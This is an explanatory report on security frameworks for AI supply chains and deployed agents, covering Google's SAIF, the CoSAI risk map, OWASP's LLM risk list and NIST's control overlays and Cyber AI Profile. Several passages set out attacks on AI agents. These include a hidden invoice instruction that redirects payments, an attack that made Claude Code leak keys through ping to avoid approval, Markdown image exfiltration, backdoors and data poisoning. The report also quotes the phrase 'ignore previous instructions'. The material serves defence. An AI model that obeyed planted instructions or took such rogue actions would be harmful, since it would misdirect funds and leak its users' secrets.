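# Security frameworks for AI supply chains and platform controls for deployed AI agents

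## What security frameworks for AI cover and what they inherit

A security framework for AI is a published set of risks, safeguards or practices that an organisation can adopt to protect the AI systems it builds or uses. Companies, standards bodies and government agencies have issued many since 2023. Much of their content predates generative AI, including access management, encryption, testing, supplier checks and incident response. The newer content covers additional things to protect, chiefly models, training data and the tools used by AI agents, which are systems in which a model plans and takes actions through tools. It also covers prompt injection, a class of attack for which conventional security has no complete remedy.

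Security is narrower than responsible AI. Google's *Why SAIF?*, an introduction to the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), puts fairness and interpretability under a separate set of practices. A lending model that treats applicants unfairly is therefore not a security failure in itself, but it is one if somebody tampered with the training data to cause the unfairness. The two areas still overlap, as Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a guide to implementing SAIF, includes biased output among the incidents a security team should prepare for.

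### Security concepts carried over

Information security aims to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines these properties with wording taken from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see or disclose information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction and ensuring that it is authentic. Availability means timely and reliable access to information. A stolen customer file is a loss of confidentiality, an altered bank account number is a loss of integrity, and a payment system that stops on payday is a loss of availability.

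A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that lowers a stated risk. NIST's glossary entry *security control* collects several definitions from the agency's publications, most of which tie the safeguard to the three properties above. One definition divides controls into management, operational and technical. A yearly risk assessment would be a management control, staff training an operational one, and encryption a technical one. The division matters for AI because much of what the frameworks recommend is organisational work that no software product supplies.

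### Kinds of document and their publishers

A risk list names what can go wrong, usually in order of importance. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a prominent list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and most agents. According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of experts contributed to the current edition, which also draws on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means more power to act than a system should have. Supply chain risks are fourth and the poisoning of data or models fifth. The other five, in order, are unbounded consumption, misinformation, the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings,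 and the careless handling of a model's output. OWASP maps its ten risks to two resources maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation: ATLAS, a knowledge base of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and CWE, a catalogue of types of software weakness.

A control catalogue is a general list of safeguards from which an organisation selects according to its own risks. The standard example is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, better known as SP 800-53. Revision 5 appeared in September 2020, and NIST made a minor release in August 2025. Revision 5 already integrated supply chain risk management into the catalogue, almost three years before Google published SAIF, so attention to supplier risk predates the AI frameworks. NIST adapts the general material to AI through overlays, which are annotated selections of controls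 for one kind of system, and through profiles, which set priorities among a framework's outcomes for one setting or technology. NIST's preliminary draft Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until January 2026, covers securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue for AI in cloud services.

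Management standards cover who in an organisation is responsible, how often it assesses risks and what it does when a control fails. The main ones are ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An outside auditor can certify an organisation against either, but the certificate covers the organisation's processes and is not evidence that a particular model withstands attack. ETSI, a European standards body, addresses the technology more directly in its specification TS 104 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems.

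Unlike all of these, a law binds organisations that never chose to adopt it, and a regulator can punish a breach. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. Laws of this type tend to state the required result and leave the choice of controls to standards and catalogues, which is one reason voluntary documents have more influence than their legal status suggests.

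SAIF doesn't fit any of these types exactly. Google calls it a conceptual framework and has built guidance, a self-assessment and a risk map around it. The map links the components of an AI system to risks, and the risks to controls. Google also helped form the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that produces shared guidance and tools, to extend the work beyond one company. Google names Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and PayPal among the founding members.

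### The six elements of SAIF

Google released SAIF on 8 June 2023, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). In the launch post, Google set out six elements:

1. "Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem." Apply existing infrastructure protections to AI systems, and build the expertise to adapt them as threats change.
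2. "Extend detection and response to bring AI into an organization's threat universe." Monitor the inputs and outputs of generative systems for anomalies, and use intelligence about attackers to anticipate what they will try.
3. "Automate defenses to keep pace with existing and new threats." Use AI to respond faster and at larger scale, since attackers will probably use it too.
4. "Harmonize platform level controls to ensure consistent security across the organization." Extend the same protections to all AI applications, across platforms and tools.
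5. "Adapt controls to adjust mitigations and create faster feedback loops for AI deployment." Test continually, for instance with red teams (staff or contractors who play the attacker), and use the results to update training data, models and detection.
6. "Contextualize AI system risks in surrounding business processes." Assess the whole process in which the AI system has a part, including where its data came from and how it behaves in operation.

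Google describes SAIF's elements as levers to use together, in no fixed order. Most of them would apply to ordinary cloud software with little change. Google traces the framework to its own practice of reviewing, testing and controlling the supply chain in software development.

The implementation guide explains how organisations should apply existing security controls to AI. An organisation first reviews which controls already apply. Data security controls can protect training data, and application security controls can protect the software around a model. It then looks for controls that need adapting. Encryption, for instance, already limits data access to those who hold the keys, but the organisation may have to extend it to the model itself, which somebody could steal or alter. Finally, it adds new controls for the remaining risks. Google also tells organisations to measure whether their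 controls lower the risk, though the guide contains no method for doing so.

### What an AI system adds to ordinary software

An imaginary company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Its engineers download an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its developer has released for others to run. They fine-tune it (train it further) on the company's past invoices, purchase orders and payment records. They write standing instructions telling it to read each incoming invoice, compare it with the order, and pay if the two agree. Finally, they attach two connectors from outside firms, one that reads and sends email and one that submits payments to the bank.

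The company built very little of this invoice agent itself. An AI system's supply chain consists of the data, code, models, tools and services that go into it, together with their suppliers. For the invoice agent, that includes the model's developer, the site that hosted the download and both connector firms. The email and payment connectors pose largely the same problems as conventional software from outside suppliers, but the model poses less familiar ones. It consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A programmer can read source code and find the line that sends money to the wrong account. Nobody can inspect billions of weights this way, so code review, a standard practice in software security, works poorly on models.

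Training data creates two further risks. An attacker can change what the model learns by planting false records in the data, which is known as data poisoning. A fine-tuned model may also reproduce parts of its training data, such as a supplier's bank details, for someone who had no right to see the original file. Google's launch post lists both as AI-specific risks, along with model theft and prompt injection.

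The connectors make the system an agent, and through them its errors become actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper with contributors from Google, Nvidia and several universities, contrasts agents with phone apps. An Android app performs a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can decide in advance which permissions to request. An agent receives its task in everyday language, and the task can change along the way, so it is much harder to decide in advance what the agent should be able to access. The contrast is weaker for the invoice agent, whose job is narrow, than for a general assistant. But an invoice that arrives with a query about an old order may still give the agent a legitimate reason to search the mailbox or write to a supplier.

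Responsibility is also harder to assign. In Google's guide, it depends on who develops, tunes and deploys the model. The imaginary company tunes and deploys the model, so it cannot leave responsibility for the model's behaviour to the original developer, who has never seen the fine-tuned version.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides them in a web page, document or email that the model will read. The invoice agent is exposed mainly to indirect injection. A fraudster could write on an invoice, in white type on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks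 and that all open bills should be paid to a new account. A clerk would not see this text, but the model would receive it with the rest of the page.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses the mechanism as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the developer's prompt, *d* is outside data that the application adds, and ‖ means placing one string after the other. The company's instructions and the fraudster's sentence so reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that it processes. The model predicts the next token from all of them, and no part of that calculation gives *p* special authority.

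Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and a poorly written application runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command's structure before the user's text is added, so the database treats that text only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this defence does not carry over to prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell commands from content, but natural language has no grammar that separates the two, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

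Developers can mark outside text with delimiters or labels, and can train a model to give that text less weight. These measures make attacks harder, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are not a hard security boundary.

Some researchers go further and claim a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts a given token into the same vector whether it came from the developer or from an attacker. They then ask how well anyone could recover the source of a piece of text from the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

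*P* = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. At TV = 1 they do not overlap and the error is zero; at TV = 0 they coincide and the best method is a coin toss. Any overlap leaves some error, and hence no guarantee.

The formula is standard statistics, and the argument depends on whether the overlap exists. It plainly does for single tokens. But a model's later layers also take in position and context, which carry clues about the source, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for those layers without proving it. Their preprint is better read as a precise statement of the problem than as a settled impossibility result. It also leaves out systems in which a program outside the model decides whether to allow an action.

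Practical experience supports the theory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and send them to an attacker's server. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, a network test that can carry data in the address it looks up. It is less clear how often criminals succeed with such attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners again ranked prompt injection first for OWASP's 2026 list, although recorded cases are relatively few. The ranking is therefore based more on expert judgement than on incident counts, though the counts may be too low if organisations log an injection under its result, such as a data leak.

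In the first element of its framework, Google used SQL injection as an example of what AI security can inherit, and suggested that organisations adapt known mitigations such as input sanitisation, which means cleaning or rejecting suspicious input. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker has endless ways to rephrase it. Google had claimed only that such measures help, which doesn't contradict David C's position. His concern is that engineers who know SQL injection will expect a complete fix and design their systems as if they had one.

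David C proposes inheriting a different concept, the "confused deputy", which is a program with high privileges that an outsider with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so the designer has to limit what it can do once fooled, with safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* arrives at much the same rule by treating the model as an untrusted component. David C measures the stakes by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the invoice agent, that means assuming that anyone who can email the company an invoice might be able to operate the agent's payment connector.

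## How risk maps connect components, risks and controls

An attacker could send the invoice agent a hostile email, tamper with the downloaded model, plant false records in the fine-tuning data, or exploit a flaw in one of the connectors. A risk map, which may be a diagram or a dataset, helps an organisation find such attack routes systematically. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* covers 15 risks.

### The steps of the method

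The work starts with a division of the system into components. Google's *SAIF risk map components* has twelve, in four groups:

- Data: the original sources, the filtering and processing that clean them, and the training data that results.
- Infrastructure: model code and frameworks, the process of training, tuning and evaluation, storage for data and models, and the serving systems that run the finished model.
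- Model: the model itself, with the input handling and output handling around it.
- Application: the product that uses the model, and any agent or plugin that the product calls.

Data has its own group because it does part of the job that code does in ordinary software. An attack on the model weights derived from data can do as much damage as an attack on a program's code. Training is in the infrastructure group because Google treats the model as the result of training on, storing and serving data.

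The next step is to mark where each risk is introduced, exposed and mitigated. A risk is introduced in the components where people, processes or systems could bring it in, exposed where somebody can recognise or encounter it, and mitigated where an organisation can act against it. These places often differ. Poisoned data can enter before an organisation collects it, and may go unnoticed until the finished model gives strange answers. The main remedies belong early in development, so a team that looked for them only in the finished model would start in the wrong place.

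"Exposed" has the loosest meaning of the three labels. For data poisoning, it mostly means that someone could notice the problem, but for model theft, it means that an attacker targets a weak storage or serving system. The label therefore doesn't always mark a good place to monitor.

The last step matches each risk with controls and the party able to apply them. Google's *Risks*, the reference page behind the tour, lists model creators, who train or develop models for themselves or others, and model consumers, who use models to build products. The table summarises Google's entries.

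| Risk | What happens | Where it enters | Where controls apply | Who can mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Poisoning | An attacker alters training data to degrade or steer the model, or to plant a backdoor | Data sources, processing, storage, training | Early development | Creator |
| Unauthorized Training Data | A developer trains on data it has no right to use | Data collection and processing, evaluation | Data selection, filtering, evaluation | Creator |
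| Model Source Tampering | Someone alters model code, dependencies or weights | Model code, frameworks, weights | Model code, weights, development tools | Creator |
| Excessive Data Handling | An organisation keeps or uses user data beyond its policies | Data sources, storage | Data filtering, archiving, deletion | Creator |
| Model Exfiltration | A thief copies the model | Storage, serving | Storage, serving | Both |
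| Model Deployment Tampering | Someone alters the components that put the model into service | Serving | Serving | Both |
| Denial of ML Service | Excessive or costly queries make the system unavailable | Application, model | Application | Consumer |
| Model Reverse Engineering | Someone clones the model by studying its answers | Application | Application | Consumer |
| Insecure Integrated Component | An attacker exploits a flaw in connected software | Application, agent or plugin | Application, agent or plugin | Consumer |
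| Prompt Injection | Planted text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | Model | Input and output handling, training | Both |
| Model Evasion | Slightly altered input makes the model err | Model | Training, tuning, evaluation | Both |
| Sensitive Data Disclosure | The model reveals private data | Several components, including the model | Data preparation, training, output handling | Both |
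| Inferred Sensitive Data | The model deduces private facts absent from its training data | Several components, including the model | Data preparation, training, output handling | Both |
| Insecure Model Output | Harmful output reaches users or other systems unchecked | Model | Output handling | Consumer |
| Rogue Actions | An agent takes unintended actions, by accident or under attack | Agent or plugin | Output handling, agent permissions | Consumer |

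### Model Source Tampering from component to control

Model Source Tampering means altering a model's source code, weights or dependencies (the outside packages the code relies on). The attacker may be an insider or may work through a supplier. On the map, the risk enters when nobody has hardened the code, training frameworks or weights against tampering. It is exposed in the code or framework if someone discovers the change there, and otherwise later, in the model's behaviour.

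Google's example is an attack on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models. One of its nightly test builds installed a compromised dependency, which ran a malicious program. Such risks can pass through many layers of dependencies, so a team may be exposed through a package it has never heard of. Google also describes backdoors hidden in the definition of a neural network's architecture, which can survive even full retraining. The invoice company therefore couldn't rely on fine-tuning to remove such a backdoor.

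The map separates this attack from the critical flaws researchers reported in TorchServe, a tool for serving PyTorch models. Google files those flaws under Model Deployment Tampering because they affect the serving component. The distinction is useful in a company where one team chooses the training code and another runs the servers.

Google's *Controls* links four safeguards to Model Source Tampering:

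- Inventory management: keep track of all data, code, models and transformation tools.
- Access controls: keep internal access to models, weights and datasets to a minimum.
- Integrity management: make it possible to verify that nobody has altered the data, models or code.
- Secure-by-default tooling: use frameworks, libraries, systems and hardware that protect AI assets without special configuration.

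The Risks page assigns this work to model creators, but the Controls page adds consumers "if storing models". A company that uses a model through its provider's interface has no weights to protect. The invoice company downloaded its model, so it is responsible for all four controls. It can restrict access to its copy and detect later changes, but it has no control over what happened to the weights before the download.

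### Who has to act

Google assigns four of the 15 risks to creators alone, five to consumers alone and six to both. It mostly assigns risks in training data to creators and risks in the application to consumers. It assigns prompt injection to both, because a creator can train the model to resist hostile input and a consumer can filter the application's inputs and outputs. Google wants every party to apply governance and assurance controls, such as red teaming and incident response, to every risk.

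Each risk is assigned to those who can apply a control, whether or not they caused the problem. Rogue Actions are assigned to consumers alone because consumers decide which tools an agent may use and when a person must approve an action. However, Google counts errors in planning and reasoning among the causes, and these depend partly on how the creator trained the model. The column therefore should not be read as assigning blame or legal liability.

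An organisation can also hold both roles. The invoice company is a consumer because it builds a product on someone else's model, and a creator because it trains that model further on its own records, so it has to consider all 15 risks. A competitor that bought the same function as a finished service would have far fewer risks to consider, but would rely more on its supplier's assurances.

### The agent extension

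The main map shows an agent as a single component in the application group. That is too coarse for a system that reads email, makes plans, remembers things and moves money. Google's *Focus on Agents* therefore divides an agent into four areas.

Information enters the agent through the application and perception layer. The application collects instructions, which a person may type or an event may trigger, and context such as recently opened documents. Perception processes this material and combines the user's query with system instructions, which define what the agent may do. Google wants this layer to reliably distinguish trusted commands from untrusted data, often with special control tokens. Given how prompt injection works, this is better read as a goal than as something designers can assume.

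The reasoning core is one or more models that turn the request into a sequence of actions. The agent often plans in a loop, acting, reading the result and revising its plan. Each result from outside can carry an indirect injection. Google ties the possible severity of a failure to the agent's autonomy, which can range from choosing a fixed workflow to composing a multi-step plan.

Orchestration covers the resources that the agent draws on as it works:

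- Memory retains facts between interactions. If a false fact gets in, the attack can persist, and poor isolation can let one user's data affect another's session.
- Tools are the outside services through which the agent acts. A third-party tool can carry a deceptive description that leads the agent to misuse it.
- Retrieved content is reference material that the agent looks up to improve its answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who corrupts the material can steer those answers.
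- Auxiliary models support the main one, for instance as safety classifiers. They belong to the supply chain too, and bring their own vulnerabilities.

Response rendering, the last area, turns the agent's output into a form an application can display. Agents often write in Markdown, a simple formatting language that the user's browser or app interprets. An attacker can exploit this by getting the agent to include an image whose web address contains confidential data. When the browser fetches the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

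Google lists two risks for these areas, both carried over from the main map. The risk of Sensitive Data Disclosure grows with an agent's access, because the agent can reach emails, files and even passwords and use its tools to send them out. Google's example of a subtler failure is an agent that reveals someone's health history while booking a restaurant table. Rogue Actions may be accidental, as when an agent emails the wrong "Mike". They may also be malicious and delayed. For example, a calendar invitation could contain a hidden rule that opens the front door whenever the user later says a certain word. Google's three controls for these risks are user approval, limited permissions and logging.

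### The invoice agent on the map

The company's fine-tuning records belong to the data group, and the downloaded weights, framework code and servers belong to the infrastructure group. The fine-tuned model is between these two groups and the application group, which contains the payment product and its two connectors.

The fraudulent invoice with white text passes through several of these components. Its arrival triggers the agent, and perception passes on the hidden sentence with the legitimate text. The reasoning core then plans a payment to the fraudster's account, and the payment connector carries it out. If the agent also stores the new bank details in memory, next month's genuine invoice will lead to another wrong payment. The map labels the start of this path Prompt Injection and its end a Rogue Action. It also shows several places where the company, as a consumer, can intervene. The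 company can filter incoming text, check the model's output before it reaches the connector, limit what the connector may pay, and require a clerk's approval.

A dishonest supplier could also spend a year sending invoices with unusual terms, hoping the company will later use them for fine-tuning. This would be Data Poisoning, which the company must handle as a creator. Stealing the tuned weights would be Model Exfiltration, and the thief might then extract bank details the model had memorised. A payment connector that accepted free text instead of requiring separate, validated fields for the account and the amount would be an Insecure Integrated Component, even if nobody attacked the model.

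### CoSAI's map as structured data

Google's Risks page lists the controls for each risk, and its Controls page lists the risks for each control, but the two have not always agreed. The Risks page names output validation as the control for Insecure Model Output. The Controls page doesn't list that risk under output validation and instead links it to adversarial training and testing. One page assigns Excessive Data Handling to creators, while the other lists its main control as one that both parties can apply. Such mismatches arise easily when people maintain the same links by hand in several places.

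Structured data reduces the problem because a program can generate every view from one set of records. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced that Google had given CoSAI its SAIF data, including what is now the CoSAI Risk Map. CoSAI keeps the map in its public `secure-ai-tooling` repository, and CoSAI (2026) lists a special interest group for it. The data model has separate files for components, risks, controls and personas (the roles that people and organisations play).

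The links between the files make them a map, which software can follow to find, for example, the controls an application developer should apply to a stored model. Software can also reject an edit that links a control to a nonexistent risk. A company could load the records into the system where it already tracks risks, or have a program check before each release that every relevant risk has a control and an owner. A program can't tell from the records alone whether the control works. A CoSAI notice describes a four-phase method by Omar Santos, co-chair of the coalition's governing board, that begins with a risk assessment for each persona and extends to integrating security into software development.

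CoSAI also divides responsibility more finely than Google. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) describes eight personas from the Risk Map: model providers, data providers, AI platform providers, model serving, agentic platform and framework providers, application developers, AI system governance, and users. The last three divide Google's "consumer" into the people who write the application, those who set the rules for it, and those who use it.

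Some companies are still hard to classify under CoSAI's eight roles. Application developers use a model unchanged or customise it lightly, for instance through prompts or retrieved content. The invoice company goes further by fine-tuning its model, so it is probably a model provider too, though the description of that role emphasises models meant for distribution. The two connector firms don't fit any role exactly. They are closest to agentic framework providers, but they supply individual tools rather than an environment for building agents.

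CoSAI's main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Its example is a prompt injection that makes a customer chatbot disclose personal information from a database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for the isolation that contains the damage, and the application developer for input checks and limits on data access. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and responding to the incident. The rule is harder to follow when a safeguard spans two products. For safety controls around tool execution, for example, CoSAI gives agentic platform providers the primary responsibility and application developers a supporting one.

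### Limits of the method

A risk map shows how components, risks and controls are related, but not how likely or severe each risk is. The invoice company would find Model Evasion and Prompt Injection side by side, with nothing to indicate which to work on first. Google gives real examples for most of the 15 risks, but these show only that the risks can occur. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as reproduced in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), organisations should go further and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using evidence such as past uses and public incident reports.

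MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View* presents expert judgements on 24 AI risks, with probabilities spread over five levels of severity. These cover broad categories of risk across society and industry, so a company couldn't use them to work out how much it could lose through one payment connector. Google leaves that work to each organisation through a control called Risk Governance, which involves listing, measuring and monitoring the risk that remains. This is reasonable because the loss depends on facts that only the company knows, such as the largest payment its agent can make. Completing a risk map is therefore an early stage of risk management.

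Many governance, compliance and societal risks do not map to any part of an AI system, according to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), which recommends that people in different roles look for risks at different stages of development. For example, a diagram of the agent's software won't show whether anyone at the invoice company has the authority to switch the agent off. SAIF's governance controls address some of these risks, but they apply to everything equally, so they don't show where the risks are.

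Risks that arise between components are a more serious difficulty, because the method is built on components. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), co-chairs of CoSAI's technical steering committee, recount an attack on Drift, a chatbot platform. Attackers stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce databases and over ten days queried the records of more than 700 organisations. Every request was legitimate in form. SAIF's Sensitive Data Disclosure does not fit, because it is defined as disclosure through queries to the model or agent, and these attackers bypassed the model and used only its connection. Insecure Integrated Component comes closer, although the weakness was one product's trust in another's long-lived credentials.

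Agents that work together raise the same difficulty. Google acknowledges that an attacker can hijack the communication between two agents and run malicious code even if each agent is secure against direct attack. This risk is listed under Rogue Actions in the agent map, which has no separate component for the channel between agents. An organisation could draw the second agent as a tool of the first so that the connection appears on the map, but it would then have to assess the two agents together as well as separately.

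Srinivasan and Rao draw the opposite conclusion from attacks that cross boundaries. They argue that teams need a map as a common language because different teams own different layers. That is a good reason to have one, particularly where the people who run the servers rarely talk to those who write the prompts. OASIS Open adds that CoSAI will keep expanding the map as threats change. Still, a common vocabulary doesn't show how an attack moves from one layer to the next. For the invoice agent, somebody has to trace the path from the incoming email to the bank, because no single entry in the map contains it.

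## How existing control catalogues are adapted to AI

An organisation that adopts AI usually already has a security programme, with rules for access, backups, software changes and suppliers. The first element of SAIF is to review those controls, adapt the ones that fit AI poorly and add what is missing. Google recommends giving this work to a team from security, legal, data science, the business side and other departments, and doing it for one use of AI at a time, because the controls needed vary with the use. For instance, a model that takes input from outside users needs different security and data governance from one that a firm uses for trading stocks.

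At the invoice company, file encryption can protect the downloaded weights as it protects any other file. The procedure for approving software changes needs adapting because it covers only program code, and an engineer could also change the agent's behaviour by adding a batch of invoices to the fine-tuning data. The old programme has no control for emails containing text written to influence a model.

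Google also wants organisations to identify, categorise and secure their code, training data and other supply chain assets, and to watch for unauthorised use. Data records should show who created the data, where it came from and what it contains, to help answer later questions about privacy and intellectual property. The invoice company's list would include the original weights, each fine-tuned version, the invoices used for each version, the agent's standing instructions and the two connectors. The review of controls depends on this list, because reviewers cannot assess the protection of a forgotten test copy.

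Google doesn't say which catalogue to start from or how to tell whether a control fits. NIST is working through the same problem in much more detail, using its own catalogue, SP 800-53.

### How NIST builds an overlay

Few organisations could apply all of SP 800-53, so NIST publishes baselines, ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts the controls further to one technology or setting. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for implementers and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

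COSAiS stands for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, a project whose plan NIST released in August 2025 with NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. It has five use cases:

- Generative AI: adapting and using models that create text, images or other content, such as an LLM assistant.
- Predictive AI: using and fine-tuning models that forecast outcomes from past data, for example to screen job applicants or assess credit.
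- Single agents: using an agent that makes decisions and acts with limited human supervision.
- Multi-agent systems: using several agents that coordinate their actions.
- AI developers: securing the development of models.

An organisation can combine overlays, and NIST lets it adopt only the suggestions that apply to it. The invoice company would want the overlays for generative AI and single agents, and perhaps parts of the one for developers.

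The most detailed material so far concerns predictive AI. In an annotated outline for a January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) described two business processes that the overlay would cover. In one, a model analyses sensor data to predict equipment failures and automatically orders maintenance. In the other, a model scans résumés and predicts which candidates will succeed. The overlay would cover models hosted on the organisation's own premises and those hosted by a third party.

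NIST first maps the attacks and mitigations in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2e2025, to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and finally tailors the controls to the use case. Google instead starts with the controls an organisation has and looks for threats they miss. Starting with known attacks, as NIST does, makes it harder to overlook one merely because no existing control relates to it, but NIST can still miss attacks that are not in the taxonomy.

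NIST assumes that an organisation using the overlay has already implemented the full moderate-impact baseline. This keeps the overlay short, but a small firm without the baseline could follow the whole overlay and still lack basic protections. Some entries are enhancements, which strengthen a base control that NIST assumes already exists. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives to the baseline assumption and plans to revisit it.

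The outline contains 11 worked examples, five from the moderate baseline and six from elsewhere in SP 800-53. NIST leaves the wording of all 11 requirements unchanged and adds to the discussion that explains each control. It suggests a new value for only one, vulnerability scanning, which should take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at risk-based intervals set by the organisation. Another 48 controls and enhancements are candidates for inclusion, among them provenance, penetration testing and output filtering. NIST has thus found many usable controls in its catalogue, at least for predictive models, but the examples are only illustrative, and NIST also invited proposals for controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

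The amended explanations can still change what people have to do. The control for impact analyses requires an organisation to examine a proposed change before making it. In its added text, NIST warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and extends the analysis to machine learning libraries and the data pipeline. This would close the gap in the invoice company's change procedure.

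### Least privilege when the asset is a set of weights

Least privilege, control AC-06 in the catalogue, limits each user or program to the access its task needs. In a conventional payments system, a clerk might be able to enter an invoice but not approve it, and reporting software might be able to read transactions but not change them.

NIST keeps the least-privilege rule unchanged and specifies who and what it covers. The organisation should set minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines. It should consider giving separate identities to the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the agents that monitor it. Each service account should have access only to specific datasets, model artefacts and computing resources. NIST expects these rights to change over the model's life and organisations to apply the control continuously.

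If the invoice company's engineers ran everything under one shared account, anyone who took over the public-facing service could read the training invoices, replace the weights and delete the logs. With separate identities, the training pipeline can read the approved invoices and write a new version of the weights. The serving system can read that version but not change it, and the monitoring software needs access only to logs and test results. The clerks who use the agent don't need access to the weights either, because they only send requests to the running model.

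A serving system has to load a model's weights to run it, so an attacker who controls the system may be able to copy them all, whereas a customer database can release one customer's record and withhold the rest. Granting even one service read access to weights is therefore a serious decision, though an ordinary access system can enforce limits on that access.

File permissions do not stop an attacker from learning about a model by querying it. NIST addresses this under SC-07(10), which concerns preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of information. Conventionally, an organisation looks for data leaving its network by an improper route. NIST's added discussion covers information that leaves through normal use of the application, when an attacker's queries reveal details of the model or its training data. The organisation should test for this, at a frequency that may depend on how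 sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. NIST assumes that exfiltration may have less impact during development and training, where ordinary IT measures may prevent it. Whether this holds depends on how well the training environment is protected, since it also contains complete copies of the weights.

One of the examples would transfer badly to language models. For SI-03(08), a control for detecting unauthorised commands, NIST advises parsing incoming data for system-level commands, much as defenders identify SQL injection. This is sensible for sensor readings, which have a fixed format, but not for the ordinary prose an invoice agent reads. The generative and agent overlays will need a different explanation or different controls.

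### How a profile differs from an overlay

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 to AI. The CSF lists the outcomes a security programme should achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function is divided into categories and then subcategories, and each subcategory states one outcome. The Cyber AI Profile is a community profile, NIST's term for a profile that applies the CSF to interests many organisations share. Earlier community profiles cover manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

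For every subcategory, the draft gives considerations under the headings "Secure", "Defend" and "Thwart", which match the profile's three subjects. A bank with no AI of its own could still use the advice under "Thwart", because criminals can send AI-written emails to its staff. Megas and colleagues leave "AI" undefined so that the document stays useful as the technology changes. Like the overlays, the profile is for organisations that already have a security programme.

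Access control illustrates the difference between a profile and an overlay. One CSF outcome is that an organisation defines, enforces and reviews access permissions according to least privilege. A profile helps managers decide how much that outcome matters for their AI systems and what is different about achieving it, and they could use it to get a budget for access control. An overlay gives engineers a numbered control and specifies which identities to separate and which accounts to restrict, so an auditor could use it to check the result.

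The draft profile also ranks outcomes by priority. High-priority subcategories are the most critical and need immediate attention, followed by moderate ones, then "foundational" ones, which are generally important but may be less urgent. Reviewers found the scheme unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), prepared for an April working session, proposed four responses, and the agency favoured the one that dropped the rankings. It reasoned that priorities differ between organisations such as hospitals and shops, and that the rankings could conflict with those in other profiles and would quickly become outdated. An organisation might also struggle to fund something vital to it that NIST had ranked lowest.

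These are good reasons, but a small company needs the help that a ranking gives. The invoice company cannot act on every subcategory at once, and without a ranking it would have to work out the order itself from the considerations and references. NIST's options also included a scale that rates how far the AI considerations depart from conventional ones as minimal, significant or substantial. A company with a sound existing programme might find that scale more useful than a general ranking, because it would show where the programme most needed attention.

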